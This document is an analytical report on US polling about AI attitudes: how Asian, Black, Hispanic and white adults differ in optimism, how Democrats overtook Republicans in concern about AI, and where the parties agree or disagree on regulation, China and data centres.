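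Immigrants are not typical of the countries they come from, though. An engineer who moves from India to California may already have liked technology more than most Indians do. If family origin matters, Asian adults born abroad should be more hopeful about AI than those born in the United States. Pew could test this because it uses panel members' birthplace in its weighting, but with about 550 interviews, only a gap of more than about 11 points would be clear.

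Occupation is another possible explanation, since the researchers adjusted for income and education but not for jobs. Sixty percent of Asian workers use chatbots at work, compared with 36% or 37% of workers in the other groups, and Asian people make up half of the AI experts surveyed.

Working in AI can directly explain little of the gap in optimism between Asian and white adults. In 2024, 76% of experts and 24% of the public expected AI to benefit them more than harm them. If a tenth of Asian adults worked in AI and were as optimistic as the experts, and the rest matched the general public, the share of Asian adults expecting more benefit than harm would be only about 5 points above the public's. The actual gap between Asian and white adults was 22 points (44% against 22%). People who work in AI could also make their friends and relatives more optimistic, but the surveys did not cover such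 ties.

Asian adults also use AI more. In February 2026, 47% of them used chatbots daily, compared with 20% of white adults. NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026) found that 66% of daily users expected AI to make society better, compared with 19% of people who never used it. If Asian and white adults were as optimistic as NORC's respondents with the same level of use, about 45% of Asian adults and 33% of white adults would expect an improvement. Differences in use could therefore have a large effect on optimism, but only if using AI makes people more hopeful. Women took up chatbots in large numbers after 2024 without becoming more optimistic, which suggests that it may not.

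The share expecting to benefit from AI was 20 points higher among Asian adults than among white adults. Asian adults had also heard more about AI, and people who have heard a lot about it are more likely to expect to benefit, but this would produce a gap of only about 3 points.

### Why Black and Hispanic adults are not more negative

Black adults are no more negative than white adults about AI in general, so experience of discrimination does not seem to make people wary of AI overall. It explains Black adults' views on particular issues much better. They were the most doubtful that AI would make hiring fairer, the most likely to think their own group is neglected by designers, and the most likely to strongly favour making companies prove that their systems do not discriminate. A person can believe that AI will discriminate and still expect it to do more good than harm.

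Distrust of institutions leads to much the same prediction and has the same difficulty. The study of metaphors for AI described earlier found that Black participants trusted AI more than white participants did. NORC found no racial difference in trust in the information AI provides, but its survey of 1,090 adults grouped everyone who was neither Hispanic nor white as "other".

An "other" category that includes both Black and Asian adults can hide large differences between them. If it were two-thirds Black and one-third Asian, Pew's February figures would imply that 27% of the category expected to benefit from AI. That is only slightly above the white and Hispanic figures, even though the Black and Asian figures differ by 21 points. NORC found that the "other" group became more negative between August and November 2025 (from 42% to 50%), but the combined figure is not enough to tell whether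 Black adults, Asian adults or both changed their minds.

White adults feel they have less control over whether AI is used in their lives than other groups do. In June 2025, 63% of them thought they had little or no control, compared with 47% of Hispanic, 45% of Black and 40% of Asian adults. This is the opposite of what the power explanation of the white male effect would predict. Age explains a small part of the gap, because white adults are older on average and older people feel less in control. The oldest and youngest adults differ by 32 points, so even if the share of white adults over 65 were 10 percentage points higher and the share under 30 were 10 points lower, that would add only about 3 points.

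Black and Hispanic adults may also see more to gain from AI. Kennedy and colleagues asked whether people were concerned that others would miss chances to improve their lives by being too reluctant to use AI. Among white adults, 47% had little or no concern about this, compared with 30% of Asian, 27% of Hispanic and 26% of Black adults. People who have been denied opportunities in education or work may hope that a cheap AI tutor or adviser will give them some. JFF (2025), an organisation that works on education and employment, surveyed Black learners and workers and concluded that AI has significant potential to help Black Americans advance. However, the survey covered only one group, so it cannot show whether Black Americans are more hopeful than others.

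Researchers could better test these explanations by asking the same people about their experience of discrimination, their trust in employers and government, and their expectations of AI. They would also need many more Black respondents than most polls have. The February survey included 505 Black adults, or roughly 250 men and 250 women. Chance could produce a gap of almost 10 points between two groups of that size, so the survey could easily miss a gender gap among Black adults as large as the national one of 7 points.

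## How Democrats overtook Republicans in concern about AI

Republicans used to be more worried about AI than Democrats. By June 2025 the two parties were equally worried, and in 2026 polls Democrats are consistently more worried, by 4 to 24 percentage points depending on the question.

### From a Republican lead to a tie

Pew has asked Americans in the same words since 2021 whether they feel more concerned or excited about AI, so its surveys give the best evidence of how the Republican lead in concern disappeared. *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (Anderson and Bishop, 2025) reports the answers by party, counting independents who lean towards a party as its supporters. The table shows the percentage who felt more concerned than excited.

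| Year | Democrats (%) | Republicans (%) | Republican lead (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2021 | 31 | about 43 | about 12 |
| 2023 | 46 | 59 | 13 |
| 2025 | 51 | 50 | −1 |

The 2021 figure for Republicans is an estimate based on the assumption that the two parties, including leaners, were the same size and that their average was the national figure of 37%. For 2023 and 2025, the same assumption gives national figures within a percentage point of the real ones.

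Both parties became about 15 points more concerned between 2021 and 2023. Between 2023 and 2025, concern fell by 9 points among Republicans and rose by 5 among Democrats. The drop among Republicans accounts for almost two-thirds of the 14-point change in the gap between the parties. The national figure barely moved (from 52% to 50%) because the two changes nearly cancelled out.

People switching parties can explain only a little of the decline in Republican concern, so most of it probably came from Republicans who became less worried. If a tenth of the Republicans in the 2025 survey had been Democrats in 2023, and were still as worried as Democrats were then, the Republican figure would have fallen from 59% to about 58%. It actually fell to 50%.

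Anderson and Bishop describe Republicans as the more concerned party from 2021 onwards, so the Republican lead probably ended between Pew's surveys of August 2024 and June 2025. An April 2025 poll by Quinnipiac University fits this timing. It found that 50% of Democrats and 46% of Republicans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, a gap that could easily be due to chance. 35% of Democrats and 36% of Republicans expected more good than harm.

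The tie may have lasted into the autumn. Clearer Thinking, which studies reasoning and decision-making, found that political alignment had no statistically significant effect on people's overall concern about AI. Conservatives were only slightly less worried about inequality and discrimination. Travis M., who wrote the study's technical report, says the data are from October 2025. But the regression controlled for other personal characteristics, so there could still have been a raw gap between the parties.

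Pew asked the concerned-or-excited question again in June 2026, when 52% of adults felt more concerned than excited. McClain and Park give those results by age but not by party, so the evidence that Democrats have moved ahead must come from other questions.

### The Democratic lead in 2026

In February 2026, 43% of Democrats and 37% of Republicans expected AI to have a negative effect on society, according to Gottfried and colleagues. A month later, Quinnipiac University found a much larger gap in strong concern, with 49% of Democrats and 28% of Republicans "very concerned" about AI. Chance alone would rarely produce a gap of more than 9 points if each party made up about 30% of that sample.

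YouGov (2026) surveyed 1,099 adult citizens from its opt-in panel between 31 March and 2 April. Among Democrats, 51% expected AI's effects on society to be negative, compared with 41% of Republicans. The 10-point gap is borderline statistically significant, given the group sizes (362 and 309) and the survey's uneven weights.

Democrats and Republicans seem to differ more in how much they worry about AI than in how much good they expect from it, whereas women and men differ mainly in the good they expect. YouGov asked people to pick any number of words to describe their feelings about advances in AI. Democrats were clearly more likely than Republicans to pick "skeptical" (45% against 30%). They were also more likely to pick "concerned" (54% against 45%) and "scared" (31% against 24%), although chance could explain those gaps. The parties were equally likely to pick "excited" (16%) and about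 equally likely to pick "hopeful" (25% of Democrats and 23% of Republicans). In Quinnipiac University's March poll, 31% of Democrats and 38% of Republicans were at least somewhat excited about AI, a far smaller gap than in strong concern.

The parties also differ little in how much they trust AI with particular tasks. In the spring survey, 50% of Republicans and 47% of Democrats trusted it at least a fair amount to provide accurate information, and 27% of Republicans and 24% of Democrats trusted it to make ethical decisions. But in a February poll for The Economist, YouGov (2026) found that Republicans were more likely than Democrats to trust AI in general.

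In an April 2026 poll of 1,001 registered voters, Fox News (2026) found that 53% of Republicans had a favourable view of AI, while 61% of Democrats had an unfavourable one. Among Republicans who identified with Donald Trump's MAGA movement, 57% had a favourable view. Registered voters may differ from adults in general.

The widest gaps between the parties come from September polls. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports that 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans considered AI's risks "very serious" in a poll of 18–21 September. A week later, AP-NORC asked 2,140 members of a probability-based panel about the pace of AI development in the United States, and 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans thought it was too fast (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*).

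The table sets these results beside those from 2025. A dash means that the source gives no separate figure for independents.

| Date | Source | Answer | Democrats (%) | Independents (%) | Republicans (%) | Democratic lead (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| April 2025 | Quinnipiac University | More harm than good in daily life | 50 | 41 | 46 | 4 |
| June 2025 | Anderson and Bishop | More concerned than excited | 51 | – | 50 | 1 |
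| February 2026 | Gottfried and colleagues | Negative effect on society | 43 | – | 37 | 6 |
| March 2026 | Quinnipiac University | Very concerned | 49 | 42 | 28 | 21 |
| March 2026 | Quinnipiac University | Very or somewhat concerned | 89 | 80 | 78 | 11 |
| March–April 2026 | YouGov | Negative effects on society | 51 | 44 | 41 | 10 |
| March–April 2026 | YouGov | Concerned that AI will end the human race | 52 | 38 | 48 | 4 |
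| September 2026 | YouGov | Risks very serious | 53 | 45 | 29 | 24 |
| September 2026 | Labow | AI developing too quickly | 76 | – | 54 | 22 |

### Why these polls do not form one trend line

The polls in the table asked different questions, and the gap depends heavily on the question, so the increase in the last column from 1 point to more than 20 in 15 months is not a reliable measure of how much the gap grew. Even a single question in Quinnipiac University's March poll produced gaps of both 21 and 11 points, depending on whether the "somewhat concerned" answers are included.

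The same underlying difference of opinion can produce both gaps. Suppose concern follows a bell curve of equal width in each party, with the Democratic curve half a standard deviation higher. If 48% of Democrats are "very concerned", 29% of Republicans will be too, a gap of 19 points. If 89% of Democrats are at least "somewhat concerned", 77% of Republicans will be too, a gap of only 12 points. These predictions are close to the actual results. Gaps tend to be widest on questions that split the public roughly in half and narrower on questions that nearly everyone answers the same way.

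Converting every gap into standard deviations does not produce a usable trend either. The gap was about 0.5 standard deviations in Quinnipiac University's March poll but about 0.25 on YouGov's question about society, which YouGov began asking eight days after the Quinnipiac interviews ended. The wording, the panels and chance are more likely explanations than the gap between the parties halving in a week.

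Pollsters also define the parties differently. Pew groups independents who lean toward a party with that party's members, while Quinnipiac University and YouGov report independents separately. If each party made up 30% of adults in the March poll and independents made up 40%, splitting the independents evenly between the parties would shrink the gap in strong concern from 21 points to about 13, assuming both halves were equally worried. But independents who lean Democratic are probably more worried than those who lean Republican, so the gap would shrink by less.

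Quinnipiac University asked whether AI was developing faster than people had expected, and 58% of Democrats and 51% of Republicans said it was. That 7-point gap is much smaller than the 22-point gap on AP-NORC's similar question about whether AI was developing too quickly, perhaps because someone can be surprised by rapid progress and also welcome it.

Changing one word in a question may also affect the answers. In March 2026, 46% of Democrats and 37% of Republicans told YouGov they were concerned that "a technology" would end the human race. When YouGov asked about AI a few weeks later, the figures were 52% and 48%. Since AI is a technology, anyone who fears that AI will end humanity should also fear that a technology will. The figures for AI may be higher by chance, or because a named danger is easier to imagine than an unnamed one.

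### Questions repeated in the same words

The question about AI ending the human race provides the best evidence of change after June 2025, because YouGov has asked it since 2023. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned in 2023. By September 2026, concern had risen to 61% among liberals but had barely changed among conservatives, at 44%.

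Many Democrats call themselves moderate, so the gap between liberals and conservatives is probably wider than the gap between Democrats and Republicans. In the spring 2026 survey, Democrats were only 4 points more likely than Republicans to be concerned about AI ending the human race, mostly because more Republicans were unsure. Among people with an opinion, 59% of Democrats and 58% of Republicans were concerned.

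Much of the increase among liberals may have come after that survey. Among all adults, 46% were concerned in April 2023 (YouGov, 2023), 43% in November 2023 (YouGov, 2023), and 45% in spring 2026. If liberals make up about 30% of adults, a 19-point rise among them would add almost 6 points to the national figure, unless other people became less worried. But the spring survey has a margin of error of 3.8 points, so some of the rise could have come earlier without showing up in the total.

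In YouGov's series, liberals became more worried while conservatives stayed the same. In Pew's, Republicans changed more than Democrats. The two results are compatible, since Pew's party figures end in June 2025 and YouGov's continue until September 2026. Republicans may have become less worried first, and Democrats more worried later. The two series also cover different topics, and a person can become more comfortable with AI in daily life without changing their mind about human extinction.

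National trends support the idea that Democrats or independents became more worried after spring 2025. In the Quinnipiac University Poll (2026), the share of respondents expecting AI to do more harm than good in people's daily lives rose from 44% in April 2025 to 55% in March 2026, on identically worded questions. If the only change had been Republicans becoming less worried, that share would have fallen.

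Optimism fell earlier in YouGov's polling on AI's effects on society, with a sharp drop in the first half of 2025. The share of adults expecting negative effects rose from 34% in December 2024 to 40% in March 2025 and 47% in June 2025, and was still 46% in spring 2026. These national totals cannot show how much each party contributed to the change.

In the 2024 Axios Harris Poll 100, an annual ranking of companies' reputations, OpenAI scored 1 point higher among Republicans than among Democrats. By May 2026 the gap was 12 points (The Washington Times, 2026). The partisan gap also grew for Nvidia, Meta, X and TikTok, all of which Republicans rated more favourably than Democrats did.

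These scores measure views of companies, which people may like or dislike for reasons unrelated to AI. Anthropic, which entered the ranking in 2026, had a partisan gap of 1 point, so Democrats do not rate every AI company much lower than Republicans do.

The same survey asked people whether their opinion of AI had changed in the past year, and 44% of Republicans and 35% of Democrats said they had become more positive. This fits the earlier fall in Republican concern, but people often misremember what they used to think. A person who went from hating AI to mildly disliking it would also count as more positive.

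### Independents

Independents are closer to Democrats on some questions about AI and closer to Republicans on others. In September 2026, the share of independents who rated AI's risks very serious was closer to the share of Democrats than of Republicans. In Fox News's April poll, 64% of independents had an unfavourable view of AI, about the same as among Democrats. But in YouGov's spring survey, their expectations for society were closer to those of Republicans.

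Quinnipiac University's March figures suggest that this is partly because independents are divided. They were almost as likely as Democrats to be very concerned (42% against 49%), but also about as likely as Republicans to be unconcerned (19% against 20%). Only 11% of Democrats were unconcerned. Independents can therefore resemble Democrats when a poll reports strong concern and Republicans when it reports any concern.

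Independents were less likely than supporters of either party to be concerned that AI will end the human race, but only partly because more of them were unsure. In YouGov's spring survey, 22% of independents were not sure, compared with 17% of Republicans and 12% of Democrats. Among people with an opinion, 49% of independents were concerned, about 10 points below either party.

Independents' trust in AI hardly changed between April 2025 and March 2026. The share who told Quinnipiac University they could "hardly ever" trust AI-generated information went from 24% to 25%, while it rose from 20% to 28% among Democrats and stayed at 29% among Republicans. The trend in independents' concern about AI's effects is less clear. In April 2025, they were the group least likely to expect AI to do more harm than good in daily life. Their stronger concern on other questions in 2026 could mean that they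 have become more worried or that they answer those questions differently.

### A large gap with majorities on the same side

In AP-NORC's September poll, 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans thought AI was developing too quickly. The 22-point gap is large, but majorities of both parties agreed. With the same gap, the majorities would have been on opposite sides if the figures had been 61% and 39%.

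The parties still differ substantially. Among Republicans, 46% did not think AI was developing too quickly, compared with 24% of Democrats. Only 8% of all adults thought it was developing too slowly, so most of the disagreement is probably between people who want AI to slow down and people who are content with its current pace.

Majorities of both parties also have some concern about AI, and the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) found that majorities of both think the government has done too little to regulate it. But a Republican can think AI is developing too quickly and still view it favourably.

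The partisan gap on AI is modest compared with those on older political disputes. American polls on gun laws and climate change often find the parties about 50 points apart. A gap of that size, such as 80% against 30%, implies an underlying difference of about 1.4 standard deviations on the bell-curve model, compared with 0.6 for AP-NORC's question about AI. In Pew's February survey, negative expectations about AI's effect on society varied less by party than by age or race.

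## Where the parties agree and differ on regulation

Majorities of both parties want the government to do more to regulate AI. But Democrats and Republicans now differ over whether they trust the government and companies to handle AI, and over how much it matters to stay ahead of China. Most of the evidence for agreement comes from questions about what regulation should achieve, and most of the evidence for division from questions about who should regulate and what the country might lose.

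### Evidence of agreement

In February and March 2026, the Annenberg Public Policy Center asked 1,330 adult citizens how much the government had done to regulate AI. The center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact* reports that 77% of Democrats, 53% of Republicans and 65% of all respondents answered "too little". When the center repeated the question in June and July, 80% of Democrats and 58% of Republicans gave that answer, according to its *Artificial Intelligence — Topline Report* (2026).

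Few people in either party thought the government had done too much (8% of Democrats and 9% of Republicans in the summer). The gap exists because 31% of Republicans, but 12% of Democrats, thought the amount of regulation was about right. The center gives two figures for independents in the first survey, 72% in its press release and 61% in its later full results, so it is unclear which party they were closer to.

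The parties also share several goals. In a September 2026 AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many wanted the government to protect workers. Labow reports that similar shares of Democrats and Republicans held each view. The parties also agreed about promoting technological innovation, which about half of adults considered highly important.

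Republicans seem to want the government to protect workers about as much as Democrats do, even though they worry less about their own jobs. In Annenberg's first survey, 50% of employed Democrats worried about losing work to AI, compared with 32% of employed Republicans.

Some majorities are so large that they must include supporters of both parties. In September, 86% of adults told Quinnipiac University that AI companies should have to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development, and 9% disagreed. If Republicans made up 30% of the sample and every opponent was a Republican, only 30% of Republicans would have been opposed. In another poll that month, reported in Quinnipiac University Poll's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026), 71% preferred candidates who supported stricter AI rules, while 51% planned to vote for a Democrat for the House of Representatives.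 Even if all the Democratic voters preferred such candidates, about four in ten of the other respondents must have preferred them too.

The smallest gaps between the parties come from polling by the AI Policy Institute (AIPI), a campaign group. In its June 2026 poll, 88% of Democrats and 83% of Republicans supported a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems. *Americans Want AI Regulation, Regardless of Political Party* (Cawley, 2026) reports that 72% of each party supported compulsory safety tests before release. According to AIPI's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), voters chose mandatory standards over the alternative whenever such standards were an option.

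A group that wants regulation benefits from showing that regulation is popular, and acquiescence bias may have raised the figures. But the result was similar when people were asked to choose between safety and innovation. In *Trump and AI*, an online poll of 1,007 likely voters in mid-September, 80% of Democrats and 73% of Republicans prioritised safety. The results list no sponsor, so a campaign group may have commissioned this poll as well.

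### Evidence of division

Democrats are now more likely than Republicans to lack confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, a reversal since 2024. That year, 70% of Republicans and 54% of Democrats lacked confidence. By February 2026, after the presidency had passed from a Democrat to a Republican, Gottfried and colleagues found that 61% of Republicans and 74% of Democrats did. The national figure rose only from 62% to 67% because the two changes partly offset each other.

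In February 2026, 65% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans lacked confidence in American companies to develop and use AI responsibly. Two years earlier, the parties had not differed meaningfully on this question.

Democrats are more likely than Republicans to want the government to do more, so their loss of confidence does not mean that they have turned against regulation. Someone who thinks the government is regulating badly has reason both to lack confidence in it and to want it to do more. Annenberg's question may therefore overstate how much the parties disagree about regulation itself, especially because it asks what the government "has done", which can lead people to judge the current administration as well.

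The parties differ on whether they trust the European Union or the United States more to regulate AI effectively. Anderson and Bishop report that in a March 2025 survey of 3,605 adults, 54% of Democrats trusted the European Union and 36% trusted the United States. Among Republicans, 54% trusted the United States and about a third trusted the European Union. Large majorities of both parties distrusted China (81% of Republicans and 73% of Democrats).

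Most Republicans trusted the United States to regulate AI in 2025, but most lacked confidence in its government in 2026. One possible explanation is the surveys' wording. The 2025 survey asked about "the U.S." alongside the European Union and China, which may have led people to compare their country with others. The 2026 survey asked about the US government.

Most Democrats still want the federal government to take the lead on regulating AI. In Annenberg's first survey, 57% of Democrats and 47% of Republicans held this view, while 15% of each party preferred state governments to lead. Most of the others were unsure. Democrats' low confidence therefore seems to be more about the people now running the federal government than about federal regulation itself.

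People who want federal leadership also do not necessarily want to stop states from acting. In AIPI's June poll, the least popular proposal was for federal law to override state AI laws.

### How the question affects the gap

The table groups questions by whether they mention a goal, a cost, a rival country or an institution. AIPI commissioned the poll behind the first two rows. The last column gives each gap in standard deviations, using the same bell-curve model as the earlier comparison of concern.

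| What the question names | Answer | Source | Democrats (%) | Republicans (%) | Gap (points) | Gap (standard deviations) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Goal | Support compulsory safety tests before release | Cawley | 72 | 72 | 0 | 0 |
| Goal | Support a guaranteed off switch | Cawley | 88 | 83 | 5 | 0.2 |
| Goal | Prioritise safety over innovation | *Trump and AI* | 80 | 73 | 7 | 0.2 |
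| Cost | Keep safety rules even if AI develops more slowly | Gallup | 88 | 79 | 9 | 0.4 |
| Rival country | Very important for the US to lead the world in AI | Pew Research Center | 34 | 54 | 20 | 0.5 |
| Institution | Not confident in US companies | Gottfried and colleagues | 65 | 53 | 12 | 0.3 |
| Institution | Not confident in the US government | Gottfried and colleagues | 74 | 61 | 13 | 0.4 |
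| Institution | Trust the US to regulate AI | Anderson and Bishop | 36 | 54 | 18 | 0.5 |
| Institution | Trust the EU to regulate AI | Anderson and Bishop | 54 | about 33 | about 21 | 0.5 |
| Institution | The government has done too little | Annenberg Public Policy Center | 80 | 58 | 22 | 0.6 |

The parties differ least over goals, even when the gaps are measured in standard deviations. They differ somewhat more when a question mentions a trade-off. When the Gallup survey, conducted with the Special Competitive Studies Project, asked about accepting slower AI development in exchange for safety rules, the gap in standard deviations was about as large as the gap in confidence in the government. But nearly eight in ten Republicans still accepted the trade-off.

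Different pollsters asked these questions between 2025 and September 2026, so the exact order is unreliable. A better comparison would give randomly chosen groups different versions of one question. The first version could propose a safety test, the second could add that the test would delay new products, the third that China might gain ground, and the fourth that a named agency would run the test.

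If the pattern holds, the parties may not agree on a law even if they agree on goals. A bill has to give someone the power to enforce it, and they disagree most about that power.

The number of answers a poll offers also affects its results. In September, Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats* found that 64% of likely voters thought the government needed to regulate AI, while 26% wanted it to stay out of the way and let the free market decide. But in a May poll by Politico, only 13% of people who voted for Donald Trump in 2024 wanted to leave AI to the market, according to *Poll: Job losses, China threats split GOP on Trump’s AI agenda* (2026).

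The difference probably arises because Politico offered a middle option, in which the government sets broad principles for companies, since Trump voters are unlikely to be less keen on free markets than voters in general. About three in four Trump voters chose either that option or strict regulation. The combined figure makes them look more united than they are, because someone who wants only broad principles may oppose compulsory tests.

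### Competition with China

In June 2026, 54% of Republicans and 34% of Democrats thought it extremely or very important for the United States to be the world leader in developing AI, according to Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026). Another 14% of Republicans and 29% of Democrats thought it not too important or not at all important. Opinions differed more by age than by party, as 56% of people aged 65 and over thought American leadership extremely or very important, compared with 26% of adults under 30.

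Democrats were more likely than Republicans to think China's AI was more advanced than America's (43% against 30%), but they attached less importance to winning. So the parties do not disagree because Republicans are more afraid that China is already ahead.

Polls that ask people to weigh safety against competition with China give different results depending on what they say about the risk of losing:

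- In the December 2025 Fox News poll, Balara reports, majorities across the board preferred careful development to rapid advancement. The careful option did not mention that the United States might fall behind.
- In April 2026, the polling firm Change Research did mention this risk to 2,702 registered voters. A majority still preferred stricter regulation, according to Swartz, in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*.
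- In a September 2026 Politico poll, 63% saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity. But people were divided on whether it was acceptable to slow down and potentially fall behind to reduce that risk, and Trump voters were especially likely to prioritise keeping the lead (Goddard (2026), in *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations*).

The last two polls are compatible if some people think strict rules, such as tests for dangerous systems, need not slow development much. These people could support the rules and still oppose a slowdown. Opinion may also have changed between April and September, as Trump argued publicly that slowing down would help China.

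Concern about a rival country can also make Republicans more supportive of regulation. In AIPI's June poll, Republicans were more likely than Democrats to support proposals presented as protecting national security. The largest gap was 11 points, on export controls, which restrict what companies may sell abroad. Republicans' reluctance about some rules therefore cannot come from a general dislike of government control.

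### The environment and data centres

Democrats were more likely than Republicans to tell AP-NORC that the government should make reducing AI's environmental harm a high priority. In Annenberg's summer survey, 58% of Democrats thought AI would have a negative effect on the environment, compared with 37% of Republicans.

Much of this disagreement probably comes from older disputes about the environment. In a University of Chicago poll, Democrats worried more than Republicans about the environmental impact of every industry in the survey. The gap was smallest for AI, at 13 points, according to EPIC's *Americans are more concerned about the environmental impacts of AI*. The parties could therefore disagree about AI's environmental impact even if AI itself isn't a particularly partisan issue.

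The parties are closer on local construction. Between Annenberg's two 2026 surveys, the share opposed to new data centres in their area rose from 57% to 69% among Democrats and from 39% to 54% among Republicans. Opposition grew at least as much among Republicans, and by July most people in both parties were opposed. Most respondents took part in both surveys, so the rise is unlikely to be due to a change in who answered. People may oppose a data centre because of electricity bills, noise or the loss of farmland, whatever their views on climate change.

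### Whether agreement is weakening

Elected local officials disagreed more about regulating AI before ChatGPT came out than after. In *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) surveyed 524 county, municipal and township officials in spring 2022 and 504 in spring 2023, asking whether the government should regulate AI.

| Officials | 2022 (%) | 2023 (%) | Change (points) |
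| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Democrats | 75 | 84 | +9 |
| Republicans | 43 | 68 | +25 |
| Gap | 32 | 16 | −16 |

The gap halved in a year because support rose much faster among Republicans. If each survey included about 200 officials from each party, chance alone would rarely narrow the gap by more than 12 points.

The Democratic and Republican officials had similar views on most of AI's risks and benefits, but the Democrats were more supportive of a wide range of policies. These included safety rules for AI systems and audits of hiring software, but also higher corporate taxes, stronger social safety nets and a universal basic income. The parties would probably disagree about taxes and welfare even without AI, so some of the division over AI policy reflects long-standing differences about the role of government.

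Polling of the public, not just local officials, also found majorities on both sides the following year. Public Citizen, which campaigns for AI regulation, cites a September 2024 YouGov poll in which 83% of Kamala Harris's supporters and 66% of Trump's wanted more regulation of the AI industry. That 17-point gap is somewhat smaller than the gaps of 24 and 22 points that Annenberg found in 2026. But the difference is weak evidence that the parties have moved apart, because YouGov compared supporters of two candidates and its question did not involve judging what the government had already done.

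Questions repeated in the same words show change more clearly, and they reveal new divisions between the parties since 2024 over confidence in the government and in companies. In Annenberg's surveys, the gap between the parties on whether the government has done enough hardly changed in 2026, but the two surveys were only four months apart. There is good evidence that the parties have come to distrust different institutions, but little evidence that Republicans have stopped wanting regulation.

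### Which party people trust on AI

Polls from September 2026 differ on which party has the advantage on AI. In a New York Times/Siena poll, 42% of voters trusted Republicans more to handle AI and 40% trusted Democrats more (Rothschild, 2026, *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI*). A week later, Rasmussen Reports found that Democrats had a "significant advantage". Quinnipiac University also found that independents sided with Democrats on AI, even though most disapproved of congressional Democrats' work.

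The Republican lead on AI in the New York Times/Siena poll was within the margin of error, but AI was the only issue on which Republicans led. Democrats were ahead by 7 points on both the economy and immigration, and by 8 on the cost of living. On AI, Republicans led by 14 points among men and by 15 among people aged 45 to 64, but trailed by 6 among women and by 32 among voters under 30.

AP-NORC's poll later that month suggests that many of these preferences are weak. Respondents could also say they trusted neither party or both equally, and only 23% chose Democrats and 21% Republicans. Another 39% chose neither, and nearly two in ten chose both.

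In the New York Times/Siena poll, 82% of voters named a party, compared with 44% of adults in AP-NORC's. Voters' stronger party loyalties explain some of the difference, but the question wording probably explains much of it, because people who see no difference between the parties may still pick one if a pollster presses them. Neither poll shows a clear lead, so their results conflict less than the headlines suggest.

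In *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, Ortutay and Sanders (2026) report that only about half of Democrats and half of Republicans thought their own party was better at handling AI, and roughly three in ten of each trusted neither party.

Naming politicians instead of parties produces much greater division. When Annenberg asked whether Kamala Harris would have handled AI regulation better than Trump, 73% of Democrats and 8% of Republicans said she would. This 65-point gap is far larger than any gap over what AI regulation should achieve. Annenberg presents it as a sign of low polarisation because it was the smallest gap among the survey's eight policy areas, and the gaps on immigration, inflation and the economy were 75 or 76 points. The question probably measures opinions of Harris and Trump more than opinions about AI.

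Republicans are less sure of Trump's handling of AI than of his presidency as a whole. In the mid-September online poll, 77% of Republicans approved of his job performance, but only 40% approved of his handling of AI policy, while 18% disapproved and 42% were not sure. When asked what Trump prioritised most in AI, 42% of Republicans chose innovation and 28% chose safety, although 73% of Republicans put safety first themselves.

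## Why the parties moved

People may have changed their minds about AI because their party's leaders took sides, because a different party now holds the presidency, or because AI became tied to issues that already divided Democrats and Republicans. Alternatively, few people may have changed their minds, and the parties' membership may have changed instead.

| Explanation | Prediction |
| --- | --- |
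| Party cues | Opinions change after leaders take sides, not before |
| Control of the presidency | Each party's supporters worry less when their party holds the White House |
| Links to older disputes | The parties differ most on the aspects of AI that touch those disputes |
| Changed membership | Individuals keep their opinions, and worried people move from one party to the other |

A party cue is a signal from party leaders that supporters use to form or change their opinions. The effect of cues is hard to separate from the effect of the party holding the presidency, because a president is the party's most prominent source of cues.

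### Whether leaders or voters moved first

Until the end of 2024, voters received few party cues about AI. NOTUS's *I Tried to Document How Every Member of Congress Feels About AI* describes a House task force of 12 Republicans and 12 Democrats, all of whom backed its 85 recommendations that year. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, found that AI did not feature prominently in either party's platform or social media posts. The main events since then are as follows:

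- In December 2024, a month after Donald Trump won the election, Republicans' support for developing AI overtook Democrats' in a daily survey run by the sociologist Jason Jones. Jones (2024), in *Support for AI Development*, gives results up to May 2026.
- In January 2025, Trump took office. Seth Magaziner, a Democratic congressman, told NOTUS that the president's hands-off approach to AI at the start of his term set back cooperation in Congress.
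- In June 2025, Anderson and Bishop found the parties equally worried, in interviews that ended on 15 June.
- On 23 July 2025, Trump spoke at a White House summit on AI, according to GZERO Media's *AI will be on the ballot in the 2026 midterms*. That summer his administration also published an AI Action Plan that opposed regulation.
- In late 2025, after Republican leaders had twice failed to get Congress to block state AI laws, Trump ordered officials to propose a "minimally burdensome" national framework, as Toscano and Stone (2026), in *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, report.
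- By February 2026, Democrats were more likely than Republicans to expect AI to harm society.
- Between January and mid-October 2026, 21 possible Democratic candidates for president nearly quadrupled their mentions of technology on X. Mills and Curi (2026), in *Democrats see AI hate as winning issue heading into 2028*, take this figure from research for Reset Tech, which campaigns for technology regulation.

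The summit and the Action Plan came too late to explain why the Republican lead in concern disappeared. Republicans could have responded to earlier signals, such as the technology companies' presence at Trump's inauguration. But in Jones's survey, Republicans became the more supportive party before he took office.

The December date is approximate. Jones surveys 11 people a day, or about 330 a month, from an opt-in panel. If they divide evenly between the parties, chance alone could produce a gap of about 0.35 points on the seven-point scale in any one month. However, Republicans have stayed ahead ever since, which chance is unlikely to explain.

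Democratic voters seem to have moved before Democratic politicians. Their concern had been rising since 2021, well before the party's likely presidential candidates made technology a major theme. In December 2025, Blue Rose Research (2026) was already surveying voters for a report on AI and the cost of living. ITIF, a technology-policy think tank, argues in its critique *Polling as Propaganda* (2026) that the purpose was to find out which messages about AI increase support for Democrats. Campaigners who test messages in this way are trying to use worries that voters already have, but their campaigning may still have helped to widen the gap between the parties later in 2026.

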